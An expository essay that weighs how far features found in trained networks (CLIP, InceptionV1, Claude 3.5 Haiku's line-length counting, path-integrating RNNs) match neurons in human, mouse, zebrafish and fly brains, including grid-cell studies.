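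The case for unit 379 would be almost as strong without the comparison to V4, because all seven arguments concern the network alone. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* added support from another method, sparse autoencoders, although the features these find can vary between training runs. Neuroscience mostly gave the researchers techniques. They modelled their artificial curves on experiments with biological neurons, and they credit the vision scientist Brian Wandell with impressing on them the importance of studying whole families of units. The ten curve units are also a small part of the 1,056 neurons that *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* surveys, so the researchers had many other chances to find a neuron that resembled a known cell.

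### Concept cells and the units of CLIP

A few neurons in the human brain each respond to one particular person in almost any form. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports finding them in eight patients with epilepsy. To locate the source of the patients' seizures, doctors had implanted electrodes in the hippocampus and neighbouring regions that are important for memory.

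The researchers had already found a cell that responded only to three very different pictures of Bill Clinton, and they designed a search for more such cells. In a screening session, a patient looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview with the patient. The researchers noted which pictures had made at least one unit respond, and later showed the patient three to eight different pictures of each of those subjects.

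The researchers recorded 993 units over 21 sessions, counting neurons that an electrode could not separate as one unit. At least one picture drew a response from 132 of the units, which responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures. The responses of 51 units distinguished pictures of one subject from all the others better than they distinguished any of 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. One unit fired for seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston, but not for photographs of her with Brad Pitt. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, her written name, and images of her dressed as Catwoman, but not for other images of Catwoman. Eight of the 132 units responded selectively to both a subject and its name. One patient, who mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, had a unit that fired for both.

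Quian Quiroga and colleagues thought that each cell probably responds to several things rather than to just one person. Some cells did respond to two different people. The researchers could show each patient only a tiny fraction of the things the patient might recognise, so if a cell responded only to Jennifer Aniston, they would have needed extraordinary luck to discover that in half an hour.

Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, reported similar units in CLIP, a vision system that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. Their example is unit 244 in the second-to-last layer, which responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". OpenAI's announcement, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a "remarkable resemblance" to the Halle Berry neuron. Goh and colleagues compare the two neurons' responses to photographs,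 drawings and text in a table that also includes a person detector from InceptionV1, an older network. That detector responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them, so the comparison does distinguish the CLIP unit from the older network's.

However, the resemblance is qualitative. The table matches kinds of stimulus but does not compare the proportion of images that excite unit 244 with the 2.8% for the human cells. Unit 244 also responds to ordinary spiders and spider-themed icons, so it is better described as responding to a broad theme than to a single individual. The Halle Berry neuron was much more selective for one person, and distinguished Halle Berry in the Catwoman costume from other people wearing it.

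The researchers who studied CLIP also chose what to compare it with. According to *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes from Bau Lab, the 2005 experiment inspired the CLIP paper. The researchers searched a large network and found no exact counterpart of the Jennifer Aniston cell, but they did find a unit for *Friends*, the television series she starred in, that fires for her. If a unit for the series counts as a match for a cell for the actress, a great many units would count as matches. The 2005 experiment also involved a wide search. A typical screening session covered about 47 units and 94 pictures, or some 4,400 pairings, but a later session with different pictures helped guard against flukes.

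Concept cells make it easier to believe that a single unit can respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. They are little evidence that unit 244 in particular does so, but anyone with a copy of CLIP can check by showing it pictures. The two systems may have acquired these responses in a similar way. CLIP learned from images paired with captions that name what is in them, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues suspect that concept cells developed their responses as people saw different pictures and words associated with the same person.

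### Counting the characters in a line

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a language model that predicts their text must also predict the line breaks. The model receives text as tokens, chunks of about four characters that are each represented by a number, so its input doesn't directly show how long a line is. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts the breaks. In their main example, the lines hold at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line.

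The model first has to compute how long the line is. Its internal code for each token includes the token's length. Attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens, turn these lengths into a running count. In the first layer, a typical counting head attends to the last line break if it is only a few tokens back. Further into the line, the head spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output amounts to a number of tokens multiplied by an average length of about four characters, with a correction if the recent tokens were unusually long or short. The heads make this switch at different distances from the line break, and together they are more accurate than any one alone. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads over two layers account for 97%.

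When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activity at each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, the "manifold" of the title. Six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. A linear probe, which is a regression fitted to the model's activity, predicts the count almost perfectly, even though the model does not store the count along a straight line. On a straight line, 150 counts would either crowd together or need an enormous range of magnitudes, while a separate dimension for every count would waste space. The curve is a compromise between the two, and packing it into so few dimensions gives it ripples.

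The character count also appears in the model's features. The researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with a dictionary of ten million features. They averaged each feature's activation at every count and found ten whose averages varied strongly and smoothly with the count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. At most counts two of them are active, and the ranges widen as the count grows.

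To calculate how much room is left on a line, the model has to compare the character count with the width of earlier lines, which it stores in a similar form at the line breaks. Other heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, do this by rotating one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A boundary head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A single boundary head would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the model has several, set to different distances, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes the two cases.

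Finally, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. In the example, eight characters remain and the word needs ten, so the model predicts a line break.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by intervening. When they removed the six dimensions that hold the count, the model's predictions became much worse only where a line break came next. They also replaced the count in the example with other values c:

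new activity = old activity − μ₄₂ + μ꜀

where μ₄₂ and μ꜀ are the average activities at 42 and at c characters. This altered whether the model broke the line, and it was enough to make the change in the six dimensions alone.

The researchers also devised something like a visual illusion. Some of the heads involved in counting also attend to the symbols "@@", which mark a position in certain records of changes to code. When the researchers put these symbols into ordinary prose, the heads attended to them as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted the new line properly. Of the 180 pairs of characters they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and most of those that badly disrupted the prediction were related to code or delimiters. The researchers probably would not have thought to try "@@" if they had misunderstood the mechanism.

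Gurnee and colleagues draw analogies between their results and animal brains, but their experiments involve no animals and they do not compare their data with neural recordings. They liken the ten count features to place cells in an animal on a straight track, and the features for remaining space to boundary cells, which fire when an animal is a certain distance from a wall. They also compare the widening ranges to the way brains represent larger numbers more coarsely. They say the analogies are not perfect, and they regard other aspects as unique to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and adds to.

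The likeness to place cells could come partly from the crosscoder. A dictionary that must describe every point on a curve with only a few active features tends to divide the curve into overlapping stretches, whatever the curve represents. The researchers also chose the ten features from ten million because they varied smoothly with the count. However, dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way, and the boundary heads, which are part of the model itself, also respond over overlapping ranges. The study's best evidence comes from interventions on the count, which used averages of the model's activity rather than the ten features. It therefore supports the curve, but doesn't directly test the features that resemble place cells.

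In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same thing in models that anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and scored the models on predicting the line breaks. Versions of Gemma 2 got between 71% and 78% right, but no version of GPT-2 got more than 20%. Size did not explain the gap, since the largest GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matter more, including the amount of formatted text.

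In most of the models that predicted line breaks well, researchers could recover the position in the line from the model's activity, and the averages again formed smooth curves. Sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 contained features that peaked at particular positions, such as one near character 62 and another near 69. Unlike in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the signal was clearest in later layers, and three dimensions usually captured most of it, compared with six in the original study.

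This is good evidence that the representation recurs across language models. Sinii and Balagansky did not repeat the interventions or the analysis of attention heads, so it is unclear whether the other models use the curve in the same way. They also ranked features by how much each feature's activity varied with position, which favours features that look like place cells. All the models learned from text, so their similarity cannot show that an animal's sense of place works in a similar way.

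### Induction heads and human memory

Ji-An and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, compared induction heads in language models with a theory of memory. An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If a passage has mentioned Ada Lovelace and the name "Ada" comes up again, the head attends to the token that followed "Ada" the first time, which helps the model predict "Lovelace".

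People do something similar when they recall a list of words in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another that was near it in the list, more often the one after it than the one before. In the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, this happens because memory stores each word together with a slowly changing context. Recalling a word brings back its context, which prompts the neighbouring words.

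Ji-An and colleagues fitted this model to the attention patterns of individual heads and measured how closely each head matched it. The heads that matched closely were often in the middle and later layers. Disabling these heads made the language model worse at picking up patterns from its prompt, which suggests that it relies on the heads to do this.

The comparison is quantitative, unlike those for CLIP and the line-length features, but the memory model has adjustable settings and the researchers could fit it to a great many heads. Much of the pattern it has to reproduce is a peak just after the repeated item, which induction heads show by definition. The memory model also describes how people behave, and nobody compared the heads with recordings from neurons. The comparison therefore supports, at most, the claim that the heads and human memory carry out similar steps. People could produce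 the same pattern of recall by some other mechanism, and the heads would then fit the model even though the brain works differently.

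## Structures predicted from a network and later found in an animal

If researchers describe a feature in a network before anyone has seen it in an animal, they cannot have chosen it because it matched the animal. Such cases are rare. The best known involves high-low frequency detectors, which are units in InceptionV1. By 2020, some neuroscientists had suggested that brains might also contain them. In 2026, a team studying mice reported neurons that prefer fine detail in one part of the receptive field and a coarser pattern in the other, and compared these neurons to the units in the network.

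### High-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1

The spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of times it repeats over a given distance. Fur and small print contain high frequencies, while a clear sky or an out-of-focus background contains mostly low ones. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen units in layer 3a of InceptionV1 that respond to high frequencies on one side and low frequencies on the other. The researchers found them while working systematically through the network's early layers, and had not expected a vision network to contain such units.

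Feature visualization of these units produces a dense texture next to a smooth area. When the researchers synthesized several images for one unit and added a term that favoured differences between them, every image kept this contrast. Photographs that excite the units often show a detailed object against a blurred background, such as the mesh of a microphone or the feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the lettering of a watermark also excites them, and the researchers don't count them as detectors of object boundaries. In artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, each unit responded over a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered all 360 degrees.

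The weights explain where the orientation comes from. A network could build such a unit from earlier units that already respond to an oriented change in texture, or it could take units with no preferred orientation and give them opposite weights on opposite sides. InceptionV1 mostly relies on units with no preferred orientation. The weight from an earlier unit n at position p is approximately

w(n, p) = h(n) × H(p) + l(n) × L(p)

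Here h(n) and l(n) are non-negative and measure how strongly the unit belongs to a high-frequency group and to a low-frequency group. H(p) and L(p) map where each group excites or inhibits the detector. If a detector responds to fine detail on the left, H is positive on the left and negative on the right, and L is close to the reverse. An earlier unit with h = 0.9 and l = 0 then excites the detector when fine detail is on the left and inhibits it when that detail is on the right. All the detectors receive input from the same two groups and differ only in their maps.

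The researchers tested the two groups with artificial patterns that each had a single frequency. One group responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, and orientation had little effect on either. A narrow stage between the two layers of InceptionV1 may make the groups look unusually distinct, but the researchers found similar groups in networks without one.

In the next layer, 3b, the detectors mainly help to find the boundaries of objects. Eight of the 20 units in 3b most strongly connected to the detectors help detect boundaries. These eight combine changes in frequency with other cues, such as edges and colour contrast, and mostly respond the same way whichever side has the finer detail.

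The image classifiers AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet have similar detectors between 29% and 33% of the way through their layers. In each network, the detectors together cover all orientations. A copy of AlexNet trained on photographs of places also has a few possible detectors. The researchers suggest that frequency detection may be "commonplace in both natural and artificial vision systems", since people also get information from blur.

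Neither this suggestion nor the earlier remark by Olah and colleagues specified a species, a brain area or a result that would count as a failure. Almost any cell with the right preference, anywhere in any animal's visual system, would have fitted the prediction.

### Two-part receptive fields in the mouse

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, studied which changes to an image V1 neurons ignore. V1 is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Two kinds of V1 neuron have been in textbooks for decades. A simple cell responds to stripes of one orientation in one exact position, while a complex cell responds to the same stripes even if they shift. Nobody had a general way to look for other kinds of tolerance, because there are far more possible images than an animal can look at.

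The researchers got around this with a digital twin, a network trained on recordings to predict how particular biological neurons respond. On the first day of an experiment, a mouse saw 5,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs for half a second each while a microscope recorded the activity of thousands of neurons. Overnight, the researchers trained four small convolutional networks to predict the responses and averaged their predictions. (A convolutional network, such as InceptionV1, applies the same weights at every position in an image.) On the second day, they recorded from the same neurons while the mouse viewed images designed with the twin.

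A neuron responds a little differently each time it receives the same photograph, so even a perfect model could not predict every response. The researchers therefore scored the twin by dividing the correlation between predicted and actual responses, r, by the highest correlation that this noise would allow:

score = r / rₘₐₓ

If noise limits any model's correlation with a neuron to 0.7, a correlation of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. The median score across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice was also 0.71.

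For each neuron they studied further, the researchers first synthesized the image that excited it most in the twin, much as in feature visualization. They then synthesized 20 varied images by making this quantity as small as possible:

(1/20) Σ max(0.85 − rᵢ / r_best, 0) − λ × d_min

where rᵢ is the predicted response to image i, r_best is the predicted response to the best image, and d_min is the distance between the two most similar images in the set. An image predicted to reach 80% of the best response adds a penalty, and one at 90% adds none. The term with d_min pushes the most similar images apart. The outcome is a set of images that differ as much as possible although all of them should excite the neuron.

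Across 500 neurons in eight living mice, the varied images drew an average of 75% of the response to the best image, somewhat less than the predicted 85%. Images that were closer to the best one, but altered in random directions, drew 55% as much response as the varied images. Natural photographs chosen for their closeness to the best image drew 63% as much. From the activity of many V1 neurons, a simple classifier could tell which of a neuron's two varied images the mouse had seen, with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that the varied images did not simply look alike to the mice, despite their blurry vision.

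Some neurons behaved like simple cells and a few like complex cells. For many others, the 20 images had the same pattern in one part of the receptive field and what looked like different pieces of a single texture in the rest. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. The fixed part requires a particular pattern in a particular position, while the variable part can contain any piece of a certain texture.

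To test this description against a simpler one, the researchers made two more sets of images. The two-part images kept the fixed part of the best image and filled the variable part with pieces of texture. The uniform images filled the whole receptive field with texture. In living mice, the two-part images drew 86% as much response as the original varied images, while the uniform images drew only 31%.

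Both parts contributed to the response, but the variable part contributed more. When the researchers blanked out the fixed part of the best image, 74% of the response remained, against 33% when they blanked out the variable part. The blanking was incomplete, so these figures probably understate the contribution of each part. Replacing the fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs cut the response to 55%, and replacing the texture with another neuron's texture cut it to 74%. These neurons seem to need some texture in the variable part more than they need an exact one.

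The resemblance to high-low frequency detectors is in the spatial frequencies the neurons prefer. Among 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, about 77% preferred higher frequencies in the variable part than in the fixed part, and about 5% showed the opposite preference.

### How far the mouse result confirms the prediction

Ding and colleagues connect their findings to artificial networks in the discussion of their paper. Pospisil and colleagues had earlier compared individual V4 neurons with individual units in AlexNet, but Ding and colleagues did not attempt this kind of matching. Ding and colleagues could have done so by showing the same artificial patterns to both systems and comparing the tuning curves.

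Both descriptions include a difference in frequency, but they have little else in common. The fixed part of a mouse neuron's receptive field requires a specific pattern. In InceptionV1, the low-frequency side of a detector gets its input from a group of units that respond to low frequencies in general, and the published account does not describe one side as tolerant of shifts and the other as rigid. The network's detectors also form a family in which either side can have the higher frequency.

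The claim that the mouse neurons respond to boundaries rests on tests in the twin. Ding and colleagues took photographs of birds whose outlines had already been marked, and replaced the bird and the background with stripes. In one set of images, the stripes were the same throughout. In three other sets of the same size, the stripes inside and outside the outline differed in frequency, orientation, or both. For each of the 1,200 neurons, the researchers then found the image that the twin predicted would excite it most. That image contained a boundary for 99.1% of the neurons, whereas most simulated simple and complex cells responded most strongly to uniform stripes.

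The favourite image had a difference in frequency alone for 39.2% of neurons, in orientation alone for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. In total, about 78% of the favourites included a difference in frequency and about 60% a difference in orientation, compared with 50% for each if the favourites had been spread evenly across the four sets. The twin's neurons therefore favour several kinds of boundary, especially those with a difference in frequency. In another test of the twin, which used pieces of natural photographs, the link between frequency and response had the expected direction in most neurons but was weak, with median correlations of −0.14 for the fixed part and 0.09 for the variable part. Nobody has reported testing a mouse's response to the images of the striped birds.

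The methods used on the mouse and on InceptionV1 also overlap a great deal. Researchers synthesized images by optimization in both cases, and Ding and colleagues adapted their procedure for generating varied images from earlier work on the first layers of artificial networks. The twin is a convolutional network, so it may most easily represent a neuron in terms that suit such networks. The photographs for both came from ImageNet. The mice were not raised on these photographs, so ImageNet cannot have shaped their neurons as it shaped InceptionV1, but it did determine what the twin could learn about them.

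Ding and colleagues addressed these worries by simulating 60 simple and 60 complex cells, adding noise to their responses, fitting twins to them and running the whole procedure on them. The simulated cells gave the results expected of simple and complex cells, so the procedure does not find two-part receptive fields in everything. The researchers also changed the starting images, the measure of difference between images, the method of synthesis and the design of the twin, and obtained similar images for the same neurons. Alexander Ecker, one of the researchers, says in the University of Göttingen's *How mice see* (2026) that the predicted images "are not fantasies of our AI model". The responses of living neurons support this, because an image that only reflected a quirk of the twin would not have excited them.

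A further check used Neuropixels probes, which record neurons' electrical signals directly. Recordings from V1 in six mice gave two-part structure similar to that found with the microscope, which makes an imaging artifact unlikely. The recordings are a weaker check on the twin, because the researchers also needed a twin to analyse them, and the more accurate version of that twin reused components trained on the microscope data.

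The people involved also overlap slightly. Olah and colleagues thank Sophia Sanborn for engaging with possible links between their research and neuroscience, and she is one of the 31 coauthors of the 2026 mouse paper. *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2023), a preprint she did not coauthor, had already reported the two-part structure. Her involvement might explain why someone thought of the parallel, but it is unlikely to explain the measurements.

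The mouse researchers do not seem to have been looking for high-low frequency detectors. A year before the preprint, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2022) presented the effect at a conference, in *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, under a name that relates it to complex cells. They were searching for tolerance of any kind, and could have noted a resemblance to many different units. In the 2026 paper they also describe "texture cells", which they named by analogy with units in artificial networks. An open-ended search has the advantage that nobody was trying to make the prediction come true, but it also means that no one had fixed in advance what would count as a match.

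The prediction was also less surprising than the researchers' reaction to the units might suggest. Ding and colleagues cite psychological experiments from 1986 in which differences in spatial frequency affected which part of a picture people saw as the object. A neuroscientist who knew those results might have expected some neurons to respond to such differences, even without having studied InceptionV1.

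It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond mice. Neurons in primate V1 typically respond to simple patches of stripes, much like units in the first layer of a vision network. Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues report in *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice* that mouse V1 neurons depart from this pattern and that their preferred images are more complex. Primates might have two-part neurons in a later visual area, or detect the same boundaries in some other way. Ding and colleagues list a comparison with primates as future work.

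Matching connections would be stronger evidence than matching features alone. Ding and colleagues examined wiring using a dataset that combines recordings from a mouse with an electron-microscope reconstruction of the same tissue. They analysed 706 connected pairs of V1 neurons and found that the receiving neuron tended to tolerate more variation than the sending one, which fits the idea that tolerant cells combine the signals of less tolerant ones. The result doesn't show that cells for high and low frequencies converge on two-part neurons with opposite effects on opposite sides, as one would expect from the weights of InceptionV1. The researchers expect more complete reconstructions to show how several inputs together produce the two parts.

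The mouse study is therefore reasonable evidence for a modest form of universality, in which mouse V1 and several image classifiers both prefer different frequencies in two parts of the receptive field. It falls well short of the very strong evidence that Olah and colleagues hoped a confirmed prediction would provide. The mouse study also adds little to the description of the fifteen units in InceptionV1, because researchers had already read the circuit from the weights and tested its components.

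### A temperature-sensitive cell type in zebrafish

A few years before the mouse study, Haesemeyer, Schier and Engert used a network to decide what to look for in larval zebrafish. *Convergent Temperature Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network trained on a task the fish perform, finding water of a comfortable temperature. The network received the last four seconds of temperature, speed and changes of heading, and learned to predict how warm the water would be if the fish stayed in place, swam straight, turned left or turned right. A simple rule favoured the movements that led towards the target temperature. Training reduced the average distance from the target from 4.6 °C to 2.4 °C, and a further procedure that adjusted how often the simulated fish swam reduced it to 1.7 °C.

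The researchers already had whole-brain recordings from zebrafish exposed to changing temperatures. In the hindbrain, they had described two types of neuron that respond to warmth and two that respond to cold. In each pair, one type tracks the temperature itself and the other tracks how fast it changes. When the researchers gave the network the same sequence of temperatures, they found units of all four types, with correlations above 0.6.

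The network also had two common types of unit that nobody had described in the fish. Units of one type responded both when a stimulus began and when it ended. The researchers called the other type "integrating OFF" because its units were most active in the cold and their activity built up over successive drops in temperature. They used the activity of each type as a template and searched the zebrafish recordings for neurons that followed it. They found no proper match for the first type, but they found 146 neurons whose correlation with the integrating OFF template was above 0.6, most of them in a narrow band near the front of the cerebellum.

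Recordings from an entire brain will contain some neurons that happen to follow almost any template, so the number 146 is not very informative by itself. The neurons' location is stronger evidence, because the researchers selected them only by how their activity changed over time, and accidental matches would probably have been scattered across the brain. Haesemeyer and colleagues also reported the template that failed, so readers know that one of the two succeeded. But the search used old recordings, and the researchers did not confirm the cell type in new animals or test what it does for the fish.

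The network was also partly based on the fish. It chose among zebrafish movements and learned from simulated swims modeled on real ones, and the researchers got the idea of having it predict temperatures from their earlier findings about the hindbrain. They trained a second network by rewarding it for approaching the target. It navigated about as well, but it tended to circle the target, while zebrafish turn more when they are heading away from it. It also had no clear counterpart to the neurons that track how fast the water cools, one of the four known types. Some of the resemblance therefore depended on how the researchers had set up the task.

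The network could barely navigate after the researchers deleted all the units of the types found in fish, but deleting the same number of other units hardly affected its navigation. Deleting only the integrating OFF units, which had led to the discovery, had no strong effect. In another version, the researchers let units have negative activations, which biological neurons cannot have. This network navigated just as well, but its units for cold were exact mirror images of its units for warmth, unlike those in the fish. The task evidently does not require the particular features that zebrafish use.

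The discovery of matching cells in the fish shows that a network trained on an animal's task, with the animal's movements, can lead biologists to cells they have overlooked. It was not needed to establish what the network's integrating OFF units did, which no one had questioned because the researchers could measure the units' activity directly.

### The fly's compass

Theorists made the most precise of these predictions without training a network. In the 1990s, several tried to explain how a mammal keeps track of the direction it is facing. An animal faces one direction at a time, remembers it in the dark, and passes through the directions in between as it turns. A model called a ring attractor can reproduce all of this. Its neurons form a ring, in which each position stands for a direction. Neighbours excite each other and distant neurons inhibit each other, so activity settles into a single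 bump. The bump stays in place without input and moves around the ring when the animal turns.

In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found a bump of activity that follows a fruit fly's heading around a ring-shaped structure in its brain. Jayaraman told Singer (2017), in *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation*, that the arrangement was "almost exactly" what Bruce McNaughton's group had proposed for mammals in 1995. The proposed ring was an abstraction, and nobody expected the neurons themselves to lie in a circle.

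A moving bump alone doesn't prove that the neurons form a ring attractor, since they could be copying signals from elsewhere. In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) tested the model by using a laser to create an artificial bump at a chosen position in flies whose compass neurons responded to the light. The original bump faded and disappeared as the artificial one grew, which is expected if distant neurons inhibit each other. When the researchers switched off the laser, the artificial bump stayed where it was for several seconds or drifted slowly to neighbouring positions. In a simpler circuit, where the most active neurons silence all the others, it should sometimes have jumped to a distant position.

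Kim and colleagues also tested two versions of the model against each other. In one version, the connection between two neurons varies with the cosine of the angle between their directions. The cosine falls from 1 at 0° to −1 at 180°, so neurons on opposite sides of the ring inhibit each other most, and moving the bump by 180° should take more laser power than moving it by 90°. In the other version, neurons excite only their close neighbours and inhibition is the same everywhere else, so the distance should make no difference. The experiment found no significant difference in the power needed for the two distances. The amount of stimulation needed to make the bump jump also fitted the version with uniform inhibition.

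These results bear more on whether a task can determine a mechanism than on whether interpretability methods work. They don't support any such method, because nobody had trained a network. Theorists developed the ring attractor model with mammals in mind, largely from what a sense of direction has to do, and researchers later found a ring attractor in the fly, a distant relative of mammals. But Kim and colleagues point out that many patterns of connection could produce a ring attractor, and researchers needed experiments to find out which kind the fly has. In 2017 the evidence for ring attractors in rodents was still indirect, according to Singer, and rodents' neurons probably do not form as neat a ring as the fly's.

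The fly experiments also suggest a stronger test of high-low frequency detectors. Researchers would stimulate V1 neurons that prefer fine or coarse patterns at chosen positions, and check whether the two-part neurons respond as expected from the weights of InceptionV1. The two-part neurons should become more active when fine-pattern neurons fire on one side, and less active when they fire on the other.

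## Training thousands of networks to see whether grid cells appear

The theorists who proposed the ring attractor designed it by hand. Other researchers instead train a network to keep track of its own position, then check whether it develops grid cells, the neurons that seem to do this job in mammals. One group has trained more than 11,000 such networks. Its results show how often this match with the brain appears and which of the researchers' decisions it depends on.

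### Grid cells and path integration

A grid cell is a neuron in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region that supplies input to the hippocampus. As an animal explores a room, the cell fires at many separate spots, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles. Researchers call the pattern hexagonal because each spot has six nearest neighbours. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, a review of theories about why grid cells exist, list four properties to explain:

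1. *Hexagonal lattices.* Each cell fires at the points of such a lattice.
2. *Modules.* Cells belong to groups called modules. All the cells in a module have the same lattice, shifted sideways but not rotated, and together they cover the whole floor.
3. *Several modules.* An animal has a handful of modules with different lattices. The spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one to the next.
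4. *Conjunctive cells.* Some neurons fire on a module's lattice only when the animal is heading in a particular direction.

Path integration means working out one's position by adding up one's own movements. A rat that has run three metres east and four metres north can head straight back to its starting point, five metres away, without seeing any landmark. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* points out that the method suits short journeys because small errors build up along the way.

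A module makes this updating easy. If each position had its own place cell, the active cell and the latest step would determine which cell fires next, but the brain would need a cell for every position. Cells that each fired at several random spots could represent more positions in combination, but the brain would have to learn separately where each combination led. In a module, a given step north always shifts activity from one cell to the same neighbouring cell, wherever the animal is. A single module has the same activity at two positions one lattice spacing apart, but several modules with different spacings can together distinguish them. Along a corridor, modules with spacings of 30 cm and 40 cm would return to the same joint state only every 120 cm.

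Experiments on animals support the connection between grid cells and path integration. Damage to the medial entorhinal cortex impairs path integration, and so does a genetic change in mice that disrupts grid cells while leaving other spatial cells intact. These experiments leave open whether path integration explains why grid cells fire in a lattice pattern. If nearly every network that learned to path-integrate also developed grid cells, that would be good evidence that it does.

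### The claim of 2018

Two groups reported in 2018 that networks trained to path integrate develop grid-like units. Cueva and Wei, in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to turn a series of velocities into coordinates, and found units that fired in lattices and bands. Banino and colleagues, who published a larger model in *Nature*, wrote that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) quote this sentence and several similar ones in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*.

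Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reported grid-like units even in a network that located itself from images alone. But their experiments give reasons to doubt that such units are ubiquitous. They obtained hexagonal patterns only with slow learning and a strict limit on the size of each adjustment. Faster learning produced square patterns, and only some ways of encoding the output produced any lattice. They concluded that researchers still had to tune such networks by hand.

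*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) also describes problems with the two original results. Cueva and Wei's lattices were square, while those in animals are hexagonal. Banino and colleagues' units looked more hexagonal, but a comparison with noise did not support the resemblance.

That comparison uses the grid score, the standard measure of how hexagonal a firing map is. A program compares the map with shifted copies of itself to find how the pattern repeats, then rotates the result. The score is high if the rotated result matches the original at 60° and 120° but not at 30°, 90° or 150°, as it does for a hexagonal lattice. Sorscher and colleagues calculated the same score for low-pass filtered noise, which is a map of random numbers blurred until only broad patches remain. Some of these patches form a rough hexagon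 by chance. Banino and colleagues' units did not score higher than the noise.

Their network also failed to generalize. When a wall was removed and the simulated animal walked out, most units stayed at the values they had at the boundary, whereas real grid cells keep firing in their grid pattern.

Sorscher and colleagues obtained much more regular hexagons in a simpler network. They prevented units from having negative activations and trained the network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells with a "centre-surround" shape, meaning that each cell is active near its preferred spot and suppressed in a ring around it. Three quite different networks all developed square grids when the place cells were broad and had no surround. With a surround, all three developed irregular blotches, and when the researchers also prevented negative activations or connections, they developed hexagons.

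### More than 11,000 networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tried to estimate how likely a network is to develop grid cells if it learns to path-integrate. They reused code from earlier papers. A simulated animal wandered around a square arena 2.2 metres wide, and each network received the animal's starting position and velocities and learned to output its current position.

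The researchers varied almost every design choice. They used four kinds of recurrent network, four rules for turning a unit's input into its activation, and three training algorithms, along with different random starting weights and penalties on large weights. They also varied the output code, so that a network had to report its position as ordinary coordinates, as a distance and an angle, or as the activity of a population of simulated place cells. For place cells, they varied the shape and width of the region where each cell was active, and the number of such regions per cell.

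The researchers could not try every combination of settings, so they concentrated on those close to the ones that had produced grid cells before. A random sample of path-integrating networks would probably have contained even fewer with grid cells.

Most networks passed the navigation test, which required an average error below 10 cm. Few passed the test for grid cells, although it was deliberately lenient. A network counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above 0.8, and a map with triangular symmetry can score that high without repeating.

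Whether grid cells appeared depended on how the networks' output encoded position. Networks that output coordinates, or a distance and an angle, did not develop grid cells, and neither did those that output the activity of place cells with a plain bell-shaped (Gaussian) response. Grid cells appeared reliably only with a centre-surround code called a difference of softmaxes. A softmax rescales a set of numbers so that they add up to 1, and this code rescales a narrow bump and a broad one in this way, then subtracts the broad one from the narrow one.

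Earlier papers by Sorscher's group had given the formula as a difference of two Gaussians with equal heights, but the group's code used the difference of softmaxes. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the formula as published, they got no grids. They then tried other relative heights, including a dense search of the range where theory allowed a lattice. One run out of 1,086 had better grid scores than the softmax networks. Two more runs with the same settings but different random starts scored poorly.

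Even the successful networks lacked important properties of the brain's grid cells. Almost all had only one module, whereas animals have several. The width of the simulated place cells determined the spacing of the lattice, so the spacing was not a testable prediction. Schaeffer and colleagues also took the best settings and made the place cells more realistic by giving them different widths and an average of about four active regions each. The networks navigated as accurately as before, but the grid cells disappeared.

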